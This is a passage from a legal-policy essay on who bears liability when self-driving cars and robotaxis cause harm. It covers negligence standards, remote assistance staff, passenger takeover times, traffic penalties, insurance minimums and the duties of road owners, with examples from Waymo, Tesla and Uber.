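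Assessing hazards one at a time can also miss precautions that are worthwhile because they address many hazards at once. Suppose there are 100 different hazards, each met once every two years, with an expected cost of $0.5 million a year each. A $2 million fix for any one of them would not be worth it, but together they cost $50 million a year. A general precaution, such as slowing down whenever the scene looks unfamiliar, would be worth $20 million if it prevented half of that. For rare events, a claimant's lawyer should usually propose a general precaution as the alternative design.

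A company that writes this calculation down risks harsher punishment from a jury. In experiments published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more for having weighed lives against costs, even though the legal test encourages companies to do this.

### Judging the software as a driver

A design claim requires expensive experts, so it makes little sense for someone with a broken wrist. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen would let most injured people avoid such claims. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) argues that ordinary negligence suits everyday crashes better and that product liability should keep its usual role.

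Koopman and Widen, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose a legal fiction called the "computer driver". A court would find the computer driver negligent whenever it drove with less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have shown in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would pay damages. The road worker would then need little more than the video to prove the claim. An attentive person would have seen the cones and stayed out, so the computer driver was negligent regardless of what happened inside the software.

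In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman divide driving into four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and set rules for when responsibility passes from the machine to the person. Under these rules, the person could not be at fault for a short period after a handover. They warn that without such limits, a manufacturer could use the complexity of shared control to defend itself against claims.

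In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors after a self-driving test car with a safety driver knocked him down in San Francisco. He alleged that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors disputed the claim but accepted in its written answer that the car had to use reasonable care in driving. The parties settled within months, so no court ruled on whether a car can owe such a duty. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) argue that legislatures should create this duty by statute, partly because that would leave liability for driving with the states instead of treating it as a matter of equipment, which the federal government regulates.

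### A careful human, a reasonable machine or the fleet's average?

Manufacturers can object that the human standard is harshest in the situations that machines handle worst. People handle closed lanes easily, so a robotaxi company would lose nearly every case involving one, even if its cars prevented hundreds of other injuries. Under Koopman and Widen's position, those prevented injuries would not offset the company's liability. A human driver with 30 clean years is still liable for running one red light and gets no credit for the crashes they avoided.

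The human standard may also be stricter than it sounds. According to *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, a New South Wales law reform commission found in 1984 that courts across the common law world had stretched the idea of fault in road accidents until it lost much of its original meaning.

Another option is to compare the software with a reasonable machine. The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed in 2018 that once computers are safer than people at a task, courts should judge them by what a reasonable computer would do. This would help someone injured in a situation that no human could have handled but other robotaxis could. It may not help if every company's software fails in the same situation, but courts can still find a common industry practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that most of the industry also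 lacked, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt safety equipment.

Some scholars would judge a manufacturer by its fleet's overall crash record. Mark Geistfeld argued in 2017 that a manufacturer should satisfy its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing shows that its vehicles crash no more than half as often as human drivers. Companies would know before launch whether they had met this duty, and fear of lawsuits would not delay a technology that saves lives. On the crash-rate evidence, Waymo could probably meet this standard for crashes that cause injuries.

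Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that a fair human baseline is hard to construct, and that total injuries can fall while risk shifts onto some people. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people, including one road worker, while a robotaxi fleet injures 20, including five road workers. The fleet causes one-fifth as many injuries overall but five times as many among road workers. Geistfeld's side can fairly reply that 80 fewer people were injured, and that insurance could compensate the five road workers without a finding that the design was defective.

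For known hazards, a careful human driver seems the best minimum standard, because road workers plan their safety precautions around what careful drivers do. A fleet's average safety record is better evidence for a regulator deciding whether to allow the fleet at all, and it gives a court little information about one crash.

### How judges and jurors blame machines

Experiments suggest that people judge machines and humans differently. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 933 trial judges descriptions of accidents in which the vehicle was either self-driving or driven by a person. The judges assigned more liability to the self-driving vehicle and treated the injuries it caused as more serious.

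People may blame a company even for crashes that someone else causes. Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who read about crashes in which the vehicle was not at fault. Participants held the company more liable when the vehicle was autonomous, because they more readily imagined what the vehicle could have done differently. This matters for a fleet if other drivers often hit its cars from behind.

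The bias can reverse when a human shares control. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to divide blame for a pedestrian's death between a human and a machine driving the same car. Participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. The 67–33 split in Benavides fits this pattern, though it also fits the evidence that McGee was looking for his phone. All these studies used short written cases, without lawyers or live witnesses, so they are better evidence that a tendency exists than of how strong it would be in a real trial.

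### Who has the logs?

Nearly every argument so far depends on data that the manufacturer holds. The logs record what the car detected, which software it was running and what it did. They can help either side. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

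In Benavides, the plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had kept the Florida Highway Patrol from getting the Autopilot data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have the key recording, and that an expert the plaintiffs hired then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything. Without the recording, the plaintiffs would have struggled to show that the car had detected the people it hit.

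Under a 2015 federal law, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. That helps a Tesla owner, but the road worker has no such right because a robotaxi company owns its cars. The worker can immediately demand in writing that the company keep the data, and can obtain it through the court after suing. If the company carelessly loses the data, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the worker's case. The company must have meant to deprive the worker of the data before the judge can tell jurors to assume that it was unfavourable to the company.

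The logs alone are not enough, because somebody has to test what a different design would have done. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida admitted Tesla's crash tests only where they resembled the real crash. It excluded daytime tests at 25 mph and allowed night-time tests at about 60 mph towards the side of a parked vehicle. For a driverless car, the obvious test is to replay the log through another version of the software. Judges could order the company to run that replay with the worker's expert present, which would help claimants more than receiving millions of lines of code.

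### Why so little is settled

Driver-assistance verdicts settle very little about driverless cars. Most of the Benavides trial concerned a human who was supposed to be watching: whether Autopilot made him complacent, whether the car should have monitored him better, and what he understood. None of that applies when a car has no driver. A jury's verdict also sets no precedent. An Eleventh Circuit ruling would carry more weight, but it would still concern driver assistance and Florida law. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the underlying question of how foolproof companies must make their products is an old one.

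Cases that might answer harder questions tend to settle. In 2023 Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, also a driver assistance system, hit and killed her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that her daughter's lawsuit against Tesla and the driver has settled on undisclosed terms.

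A trial could have shown how the law applies to an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, in this case low sun, stopped cars and a pedestrian on a highway. It could also have examined NHTSA's concern that the system fails to detect when its cameras' view is impaired. NHTSA is still investigating that concern, but its investigation will not determine what a claimant must prove.

Driverless cases have also ended in settlements. Uber settled with the family of Elaine Herzberg, whom one of its test cars killed in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise settled with the woman its car dragged in 2023. Both sides have good reasons to settle. Suppose a company expects 40 similar claims and thinks that losing the first in court would add $500,000 to the cost of each. It could sensibly pay up to $20 million extra to avoid that ruling, and the injured person would get more money sooner. But the next injured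 person has no precedent to rely on. They often can't get the logs from the earlier case either, because settlements and court orders commonly keep them confidential.

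## When does responsibility fall on the operator, remote staff or the person in the car?

Some crashes result from decisions by managers or remote staff, such as keeping robotaxis running in a storm or giving a car the wrong answer. The injured person can sue for ordinary negligence without proving that the software was defective. In the US the operator will usually pay, because employers are liable for careless mistakes that their employees make at work. The person in the car bears little responsibility unless the system can prompt them to take over.

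### The operator's own decisions

An operator decides where its cars drive. Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 US operating areas before it paused all freeway driving in November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A road worker injured on a freeway could use the other eight areas as evidence against Waymo, because they show that the company could run a service without freeways.

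An operator also decides when to suspend service. Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the San Francisco power cut. Its cars encountered dark traffic lights from about noon. At about 3 pm, it began returning cars to depots because some of its own buildings had lost power. Requests to remote staff rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

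A claimant would say Waymo had nearly six hours' notice. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble until 5 pm, which would reduce that to 55 minutes. A jury would probably want to know whether anyone had decided in advance how many unanswered requests should stop the service. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so a trigger of this kind was feasible.

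Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. If he is right, a claimant would have to show that a reasonable fleet manager would have acted sooner and that the delay harmed them, but would not need to propose a safer design. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes that day. The patient would still have to prove that faster treatment would have led to a better outcome.

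It is harder to decide how long to keep driving with a known fault, as Waymo did on freeways in the autumn. A careful operator would set a limit before restarting, such as two recurrences of the fault after a repair, because a manager who judges each incident separately can always call the latest one isolated.

### Paying passengers

Many states hold a common carrier, a business that transports the public for money, to a higher standard of care than an ordinary driver. California's Civil Code requires anyone who carries people for reward to use "the utmost care and diligence". It also requires the carrier to provide safe vehicles, and no amount of care excuses an unsafe one. If driving software counts as part of the vehicle, that rule comes close to strict liability towards passengers.

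No US court appears to have applied a carrier's duties to a robotaxi. But California's supreme court held in 2005 that a theme-park ride could count as a carrier, and a robotaxi seems to qualify much more easily. The standard varies by state, and New York's highest court dropped the higher standard of care for carriers in 1998 in favor of reasonable care.

The higher duty protects passengers but not people outside the car. If a robotaxi enters a closed lane and injures both its passenger and a road worker, the passenger has less to prove than the worker.

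California also requires a driverless carrier to write a passenger safety plan that covers how passengers can reach the company during a ride and how staff respond to danger inside or outside the car. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) records that state staff asked Waymo in May for more information about protecting riders during major disruptions, and approved the updated plan in August. A claimant can use such a plan to show that the company failed to meet its own standard, for example if the plan promises prompt contact but nobody calls a passenger whose car has stopped in rising water.

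San Diego's transit agency objected that Waymo cars might block its buses and trolleys in a power cut. Huneycutt explains that the staff could not consider this objection because the DMV oversees safe driving on public roads.

### One company or several

Waymo develops the driving system and runs most of the service, so it cannot blame a separate operator. A claimant can plead both a design defect and careless management, then use the evidence to determine which was worse.

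Combining the two roles may also help the company avoid strict product liability. That doctrine developed around businesses that sell products, and a robotaxi company sells rides. Courts have extended it to companies that lease products, but they do not appear to have decided whether it covers a company that builds a driving system only for its own fleet. If a court ruled that it does not, injured people would have to rely on negligence claims and, if they were passengers, on the company's duty as a carrier.

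Where the roles are separate, the fleet company has its own duties. Crowell & Moring argues that a rental company may escape strict liability for a design defect but must still maintain its cars and avoid unsafe modifications. For a robotaxi, maintenance would include cleaning the sensors and installing updates.

The companies usually divide the cost by contract. Under an indemnity, one company promises to repay another's losses. Suppose a jury awards a passenger $10 million and puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the fleet company. The developer has promised to repay any loss "caused by the automated driving system". If that promise covers the crash, the fleet company gets its $3 million back.

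But suppose the car drove into a flood after the fleet company ignored a weather warning. The software should have stopped at the water, and the fleet company should have kept the car at the depot. The indemnity has no rule for cases where both companies are at fault, so they will argue about it. Their contract doesn't reduce what the passenger can claim, and if the developer goes bankrupt, the fleet company has to bear its own share.

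### What remote staff control

Remote assistance means giving a car information or advice, while remote driving means steering and braking it from a distance. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these their staff do. The trucking company Aurora replied that its staff can only advise (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). The other replies show that the boundary between assistance and driving differs between companies.

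| Company | What remote staff can do | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | A tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, never used outside training by February 2026 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards | As a last resort, driving at up to 10 mph |

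A Tesla employee who steers a car at 10 mph is driving it, so a court can judge that person like any other driver. A Waymo employee who answers a question is more like a pedestrian who waves a driver into traffic, and US courts already disagree about when a person who waves carelessly is liable.

Remote staff also do some of what the law expects of a driver after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

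Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one for every 43 vehicles, though not all of the vehicles are on the road at once. About half of the staff work in the Philippines. In its reply to the senator, Waymo said that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo called the number a trade secret. It also said that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, so a raw count would overstate how much they depend on people. That is a fair point, but Waymo could publish how many answers changed what a car did.

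### One request, step by step

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan incorrectly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports no crash.

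Suppose the car had hit a child.

| Step | What happened in Austin | Who could be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The car asks | It had already stopped, but was unsure about the bus | The developer, if the system should have recognised the signals itself or asked a clearer question |
| The request reaches a person | A worker received it | The operator, if the connection was poor or the queue too long |
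| The person answers | The worker gave the wrong answer | The worker, and the operator as employer or for poor training |
| The car acts | It passed the bus with the stop arms still out | The developer, if the system should have rejected the answer |

The worker's mistake is the easiest to prove, because Waymo logs every interaction. Suing the worker personally would make little sense, since the employer can pay and the worker probably can't. If an outside firm employs the worker, as with Waymo's staff in the Philippines, Waymo might argue that the firm is responsible. But that argument would be weaker because Waymo trains and directly supervises these workers.

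The last step is the most damaging for the developer. All seven companies told the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but in Austin the car stopped and then drove on because of a one-word answer. A claimant could propose, as a safer design, a system that requires a second opinion before passing anything that looks like a school bus.

Neither a slow connection nor the lack of a US driving licence seems likely to explain the mistake, though the senator's report also suggests both as possible causes. The worker was in Michigan, where Waymo's median delay is about 0.15 seconds each way, and the car was standing still. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, which may have made it look inactive to someone watching through a camera, though that would not excuse Waymo.

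### When hundreds of cars ask at once

A long queue can form quickly when requests arrive even slightly faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose each request takes a worker 30 seconds, so that 70 workers can answer 140 a minute. If 160 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait more than four minutes. Waymo has not published its request rate.

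During the worst hours of the power cut, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Ordinary traffic caused some of these stops. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops as cars.

No individual worker is to blame for a queue like this. The operator chose how many staff to have and how long to keep sending out cars. The developer chose to make each car wait in place for an answer, though other designs exist. An Aurora truck that gets no answer is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, although this would be harder on a crowded city street.

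Statements by Waymo and Zoox would help a claimant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company set up the confirmation requests during its early deployment and is now "refining them to match our current scale". The fleet had therefore outgrown the procedure. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. A court could treat this practice as evidence of what a careful operator does.

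A long power cut is foreseeable in a city that prepares for earthquakes, which weakens Waymo's possible defence that its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts and that this one was extraordinary.

More staff would not have solved the whole problem. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have needed to free them in a particular order. A worker who sees one car's request at a time cannot tell which car to free first.

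There are still few legal rules for remote staffing. California's April 2026 rules set qualifications and training for remote staff, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). No federal rule limits how long a car may wait for an answer from remote staff. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that covers remote staff's location and qualifications, as well as connection delays, and NACTO wants NHTSA to specify what it expects of remote assistance.

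### Asking the person in the car to take over

A robotaxi passenger is not responsible for the driving but can still cause harm, for instance by opening a door into a cyclist's path. In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road until the system asks them to take over.

US federal rules set no minimum warning time before a driver must take over. UN Regulation No. 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself, except after a severe failure. Mercedes also used ten seconds for Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale in the US, which worked at up to 40 mph. At that speed a car covers about 180 metres in ten seconds.

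Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most people to take the wheel, but not always enough to drive well. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to deal with an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted faster but generally made worse decisions. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, though the slowest might have hurried in an emergency. A 2019 review of 129 studies found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

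Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking the wheel for their steering to settle. Most experiments of this kind used simulators and people who expected something to happen. Someone who has used a self-driving system for months without an alert may do worse.

These results should affect how a court judges the person. If ordinary people often need 12 seconds, someone who takes 12 has hardly been careless, and there is a stronger claim against the manufacturer for giving too little warning. Someone who was asleep or had climbed into the back seat is in a much weaker position. The car's records can usually show when the alert sounded and what the person did next.

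If the system misreads a work zone and drives between the cones without alerting the person in the driver's seat, it has not handed over control, and that person has done nothing wrong by watching a film. But California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles defined the operator as the person in the driver's seat, even while the system drives. That definition suits a test driver much better than a customer who has been told they may look away.

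Some manufacturers have offered to take responsibility. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. In 2022 the press reported a similar promise from Mercedes for Drive Pilot. The wording matters, because a promise to pay for defects covers less than a promise to pay whenever the car drives badly. It also matters whether the promise covers the seconds after an alert, when a dispute is most likely.

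### The Uber safety driver

The best-known prosecution is that of Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in an Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

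Federal investigators found that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one and did too little to check that the remaining person was watching. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Only Vasquez was prosecuted, although she was the employee with the least control over the staffing, monitoring and design of the cars.

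The Vasquez case is of little relevance to customers, because Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road. It is more relevant as a warning to remote staff, whose mistakes are also easy to identify from a recording. But a remote worker answering queued questions has less time and context than Vasquez had, so criminal negligence should be harder to prove.

### Traffic penalties when nobody drives

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and let it go because there was no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, meaning the company that makes the driving technology.

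According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer can leave a notice of noncompliance in the car with the registration papers, hand it to a company representative or send it to the company. The manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

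The notice is an allegation and carries no fine of its own. It matters because the DMV controls permits, and a robotaxi company worries far more about its permit than about the price of a ticket. Repeated notices could also reveal a pattern that no single officer would see. The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices officers have issued, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the notices are working.

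Parking tickets already go to the company as the vehicle's registered owner. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counts 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. The daily average rose from about 11 to 21, but the number of trips also grew.

Texas took a different approach in 2017. Its traffic law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the operator while the system is engaged, whether or not they are in the vehicle. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets came from one parking habit, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). One software change could presumably have prevented most of them.

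The Texas rule is clear for a robotaxi fleet but less so for a privately owned self-driving car. The buyer owns the computer and sensors, while the manufacturer usually keeps the rights to the software, so either could be the "owner" of the system. The rule also applies only to traffic law, so it does not decide who must compensate an injured person.

### Insurance minimums

California requires a company that tests or deploys self-driving vehicles to carry $5 million of coverage, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. An ordinary driver there needs only $30,000 of coverage for injuries to one person. Greenberg Traurig lists similar amounts to California's $5 million for driverless testing in Nevada and Arizona.

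Florida requires $1 million in cover for driverless ride services. Texas requires the amount that state law already sets, which for an ordinary car is $30,000 for one person's injuries and $60,000 for everyone hurt in a crash. The statutes are more specific than the firm's account, which says that both states require commercial-level cover without a stated amount.

A company can owe more than the minimum insurance it must carry. The jury in Benavides valued the losses from one crash at about $129 million, nearly 26 times California's minimum. Alphabet could pay the difference, but a small operator might go bankrupt and leave the injured person with only the insurance.

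## When does the owner of the road share the blame?

Public bodies own most roads. They are usually liable for a dangerous fault only if they created it, or if they knew or should have known about it in time to act. Statutes also protect them from many claims that a private company would face.

No court appears to have decided whether a road owner is liable when driving software misreads its road, and no self-driving car company and public body seem to have gone to court over the question. Their known disputes are about other matters, such as Waymo's 2022 lawsuit to stop California's DMV from releasing what the company called trade secrets. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Tort Liability for TxDOT from C/AV Technologies* (2023) also found little case law on self-driving vehicles and state road agencies. The best guide is therefore the law on crashes involving human drivers.

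### California's rule on dangerous roads

Someone who sues a Californian city or the state over an unsafe road must prove four things, which Justice Groban (2023), in *Tansavatdi v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes*, set out:

1. The road was in a dangerous condition when the injury happened.
2. The condition caused the injury.
3. The condition created a reasonably foreseeable risk of that kind of injury.
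4. Either a public employee wrongfully created the condition, or the public body had notice of it early enough to protect people.

According to Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 835.2*, a public body has notice if it knew of the danger, or if the condition had lasted so long and was so obvious that a careful body would have found it.

A condition counts as dangerous only if it creates a substantial risk to people who use the road "with due care". In *Chowdhury v. City of Los Angeles*, Judge Boren (1995) rejected the claim because it did not meet this requirement. A power cut in April 1990 put out the signals at 15 intersections. A city repairman put all eight of his portable stop signs at one of them. At another, nearly four hours after the power failed, a speeding van drove through without stopping and killed Mohammed Chowdhury, who had stopped before crossing.

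The trial court awarded his family $1,185,000, but the appeals court reversed the award. California law requires drivers to treat a dead signal as a stop sign, so the intersection was safe for anyone who obeyed the law. The city could have been liable if the signals had shown green in every direction, because that would have misled drivers.

Design immunity can also defeat a claim. The public body must show that the design caused the accident, that someone with authority approved it before construction, and that substantial evidence supported it as reasonable. The immunity is meant to stop juries from second-guessing officials who have already weighed the risks. But in Tansavatdi, where a cyclist died on a block without a bike lane, the court held that this immunity does not automatically excuse a city from warning about a known danger. Midpage's *Tansavatdi v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes*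 (2023), summarising an earlier case, notes that a public body can lose the immunity if changed conditions make an approved design dangerous.

California also protects public bodies from liability for failing to put up a sign, unless the sign was needed to warn of a concealed trap, the legal term for a danger that a careful person would not have noticed.

### Policy choices and damage caps

Most US states and the federal government have some immunity for policy choices. This immunity usually covers a decision about which streets to repaint first, but usually not a crew's painting a line in the wrong place.

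Hansen, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigate Potential Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Liability Issues Within TxDOT*, analysed the law for the Texas Department of Transportation. Texas law protects the department from liability for its road design choices and does not require it to design for future kinds of vehicle. For an ordinary danger such as a damaged guardrail, the injured person must show that the department actually knew about it. For an excavation or an obstruction in the road, the injured person need only show that the department should have known about it.

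A successful claimant can collect at most $250,000 from the state, and everyone injured in the same crash can collect at most a combined $500,000. A claimant who is more than 50% responsible gets nothing.

### Sections 41 and 58 in England

Section 41 of England's Highways Act 1980 requires highway authorities to maintain public roads. Under the test that Lord Justice Carnwath (2006) repeated in *Department for Transport, Environment & the Regions v MacDonald Ltd & Ors*, the injured person must show that the road was dangerous for traffic and that a failure to maintain it caused the danger. Even then, the authority is not liable if it proves under section 58 that it took reasonable care.

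Section 58, in *Part IV Maintenance of Highways*, requires courts to consider the traffic the authority should have expected, what it knew about the danger and, if it could not have repaired the road in time, what warnings it displayed. A shortage of money is no defence, as the High Court confirmed in *Sammut v Kent* (2026).

Maintenance under section 41 means physical repair. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver hit a bus beyond a sharp crest, where the council had once painted "SLOW" on the road but had not replaced the marking. The House of Lords held that the section does not cover signs or painted warnings, and that drivers must generally take the road as they find it. Lord Hoffmann accepted an exception when an authority has led drivers to expect something about a road, since it must not create a trap for careful motorists who rely on that expectation.

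### A line that people can read and software cannot

Suppose a robotaxi follows a faded lane line into a barrier at a place where human drivers have no trouble. Under existing law, the road owner would probably win a lawsuit over the crash. In England, the duty to repair a road does not include repainting its lines. In California, the city would argue that the road was safe for anyone who used it with due care.

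Hansen and colleagues work through a similar example. Hail damages a temporary sign that warns of a broken guardrail. People can still read the sign, but a driverless truck cannot, and the truck hits the guardrail and falls off the road. They conclude that the truck's owner would recover nothing, because the department had given a sufficient warning for humans and did not know that the truck could not read the sign, and because the owner would be more than half responsible.

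This reasoning depends heavily on whether the road's owner knew, or should have known, about the problem. A road inspector cannot tell by looking that a sign confuses a particular company's software, so a court could hardly say that the inspector should have noticed. But once a company has told a city that its cars misread a certain line, the city can no longer claim ignorance, though it can still argue that the line is not dangerous.

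There are good reasons to leave the burden on the manufacturer:

- The manufacturer can keep its cars off roads they cannot read.
- Only the manufacturer knows what its software misreads. Two companies with different sensors may have trouble with different signs, so a city would not know which standard to meet.
- Taxpayers would otherwise pay to adapt roads for private fleets. The institute's interviews with transport practitioners found that private operators were not asking for special infrastructure anyway.
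- Roads will always have some faded lines and badly placed cones. A company that could pass the cost to cities would have less reason to make its software cope with them.

The best argument for requiring road owners to keep roads readable by machines is that they can sometimes remove a hazard far more cheaply than anyone else. If a $500 repaint would stop several companies' cars from misreading a line, it makes little sense to have each company rewrite its software. The repaint would also help human drivers. In tests of road markings under 24 simulated weather conditions, reported by Global Highways, the human eye could read every marking that a camera could, and some that the camera could not.

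The association of state road agencies asked NHTSA for clear expectations about the lane markings, signals and connectivity that agencies should provide, according to AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Comments on Automated Vehicle Rule Review*. The 2023 edition of the federal manual on signs and markings has a part on automated vehicles, but that part mostly gives planners points to consider.

In Britain, the wording of section 58 leaves some room for the law to change, because robotaxis may become part of the traffic that an authority should expect. But *Sammut* suggests that courts would be cautious. *Pedestrians on the carriageway*, by Weightmans, the law firm that defended the council, explains that a woman tripped on a pothole 30 to 40 mm deep while walking on a road with no pavement. The council repaired defects once they were 20 mm deep on pavements and 50 mm deep on carriageways, and the court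 did not apply the pavement standard just because pedestrians used the road.

A council might be in a weaker position if it had approved the road for self-driving cars. ITS International reports that an adviser at the Association of British Insurers thought insurers could then recover money from the council if unreadable markings contributed to a crash. Approval could create the kind of expectation Lord Hoffmann described.

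On balance, the manufacturer should be liable by default. A road owner should share liability when a marking has become too poor for careful human drivers, or when a company has reported a specific hazard that the owner could have fixed cheaply but did not.

### A dark traffic signal

If a robotaxi crosses a dark junction after a power cut like the one in San Francisco in 2025 and collides with another car, the city would probably not be liable under *Chowdhury*. The court in *Boren* also thought that a city could not be expected to protect every junction in a widespread power cut.

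The electricity company is also hard to hold liable. In *White v. Southern California Edison* (1994), a California appeals court held that a utility owed motorists no general duty to keep streetlights working. A dead traffic signal is different, but the utility would make the same argument that it can't be responsible to everyone who uses a road in the dark.

That leaves the two drivers, the human and the robotaxi's software. If the human failed to stop, most of the blame should fall on them. If the robotaxi pulled out in front of someone or stopped in the middle of the junction, its company would have to answer for it. The city would face a serious claim if the power came back and its signals showed green in conflicting directions.

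### A work zone that nobody published, or that a crew marked wrongly

If a contractor closes a lane with the correct signs and cones but nobody adds the closure to a map or data feed, the road agency has probably done enough, because drivers are supposed to learn about closures from what is on the road. NACTO (2025), which represents city transport officials, likewise told the US transport department that automated vehicles "must not rely on static maps", because cities close and rearrange lanes all the time. A robotaxi company would therefore bear most of the loss if its car ignored the cones, as Waymo's cars did in 2026.

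The blame shifts if the contractor leaves a gap in the cones that leads traffic towards an open trench. A careful human might follow the same path, so the gap could count as a concealed trap under California law. The contractor would be the main defendant. The agency could share the blame if its inspectors had seen the gap, and so could a map supplier that had received the correct layout and failed to pass it on. A Texas statute protects state highway contractors who followed the relevant contract documents, so the approved traffic plan would be essential evidence there.

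The robotaxi company would have an unusual advantage in this dispute. Crews often move cones after a crash, but the car's cameras would have recorded where the cones were.

### A flooded underpass

When a robotaxi drives into deep water in an underpass and its passenger is injured, the road owner has a strong defence if the water came from one exceptional storm. Carnwath repeats the English rule that an occasional flood does not show a failure to maintain the road, but his court held that a drain left blocked for a long time can show such a failure.

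In *Burnside v Emerson* (1968), the leading English case, a bus driver testified that the road always flooded after rain. A robotaxi fleet's records could provide much better evidence, with the date and depth of every flood. But they would also show that the company knew the underpass flooded and kept sending cars through it.

Automatic reports can also make the road owner liable. In another example from Hansen and colleagues, a vehicle reports ice on a bridge to the Texas department. The department's system lists bridges in the order reports arrive rather than by urgency. Four hours later, a truck crashes on the ice. The researchers conclude that the department could be liable for the injuries because it actually knew about the ice and had neither treated the bridge nor warned drivers.

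One proposal is for companies to send agencies regular, selected reports instead of a constant stream of data. That would be sensible for potholes, but a flood report could arrive after someone has already driven into the water.

### Dividing a $1 million loss

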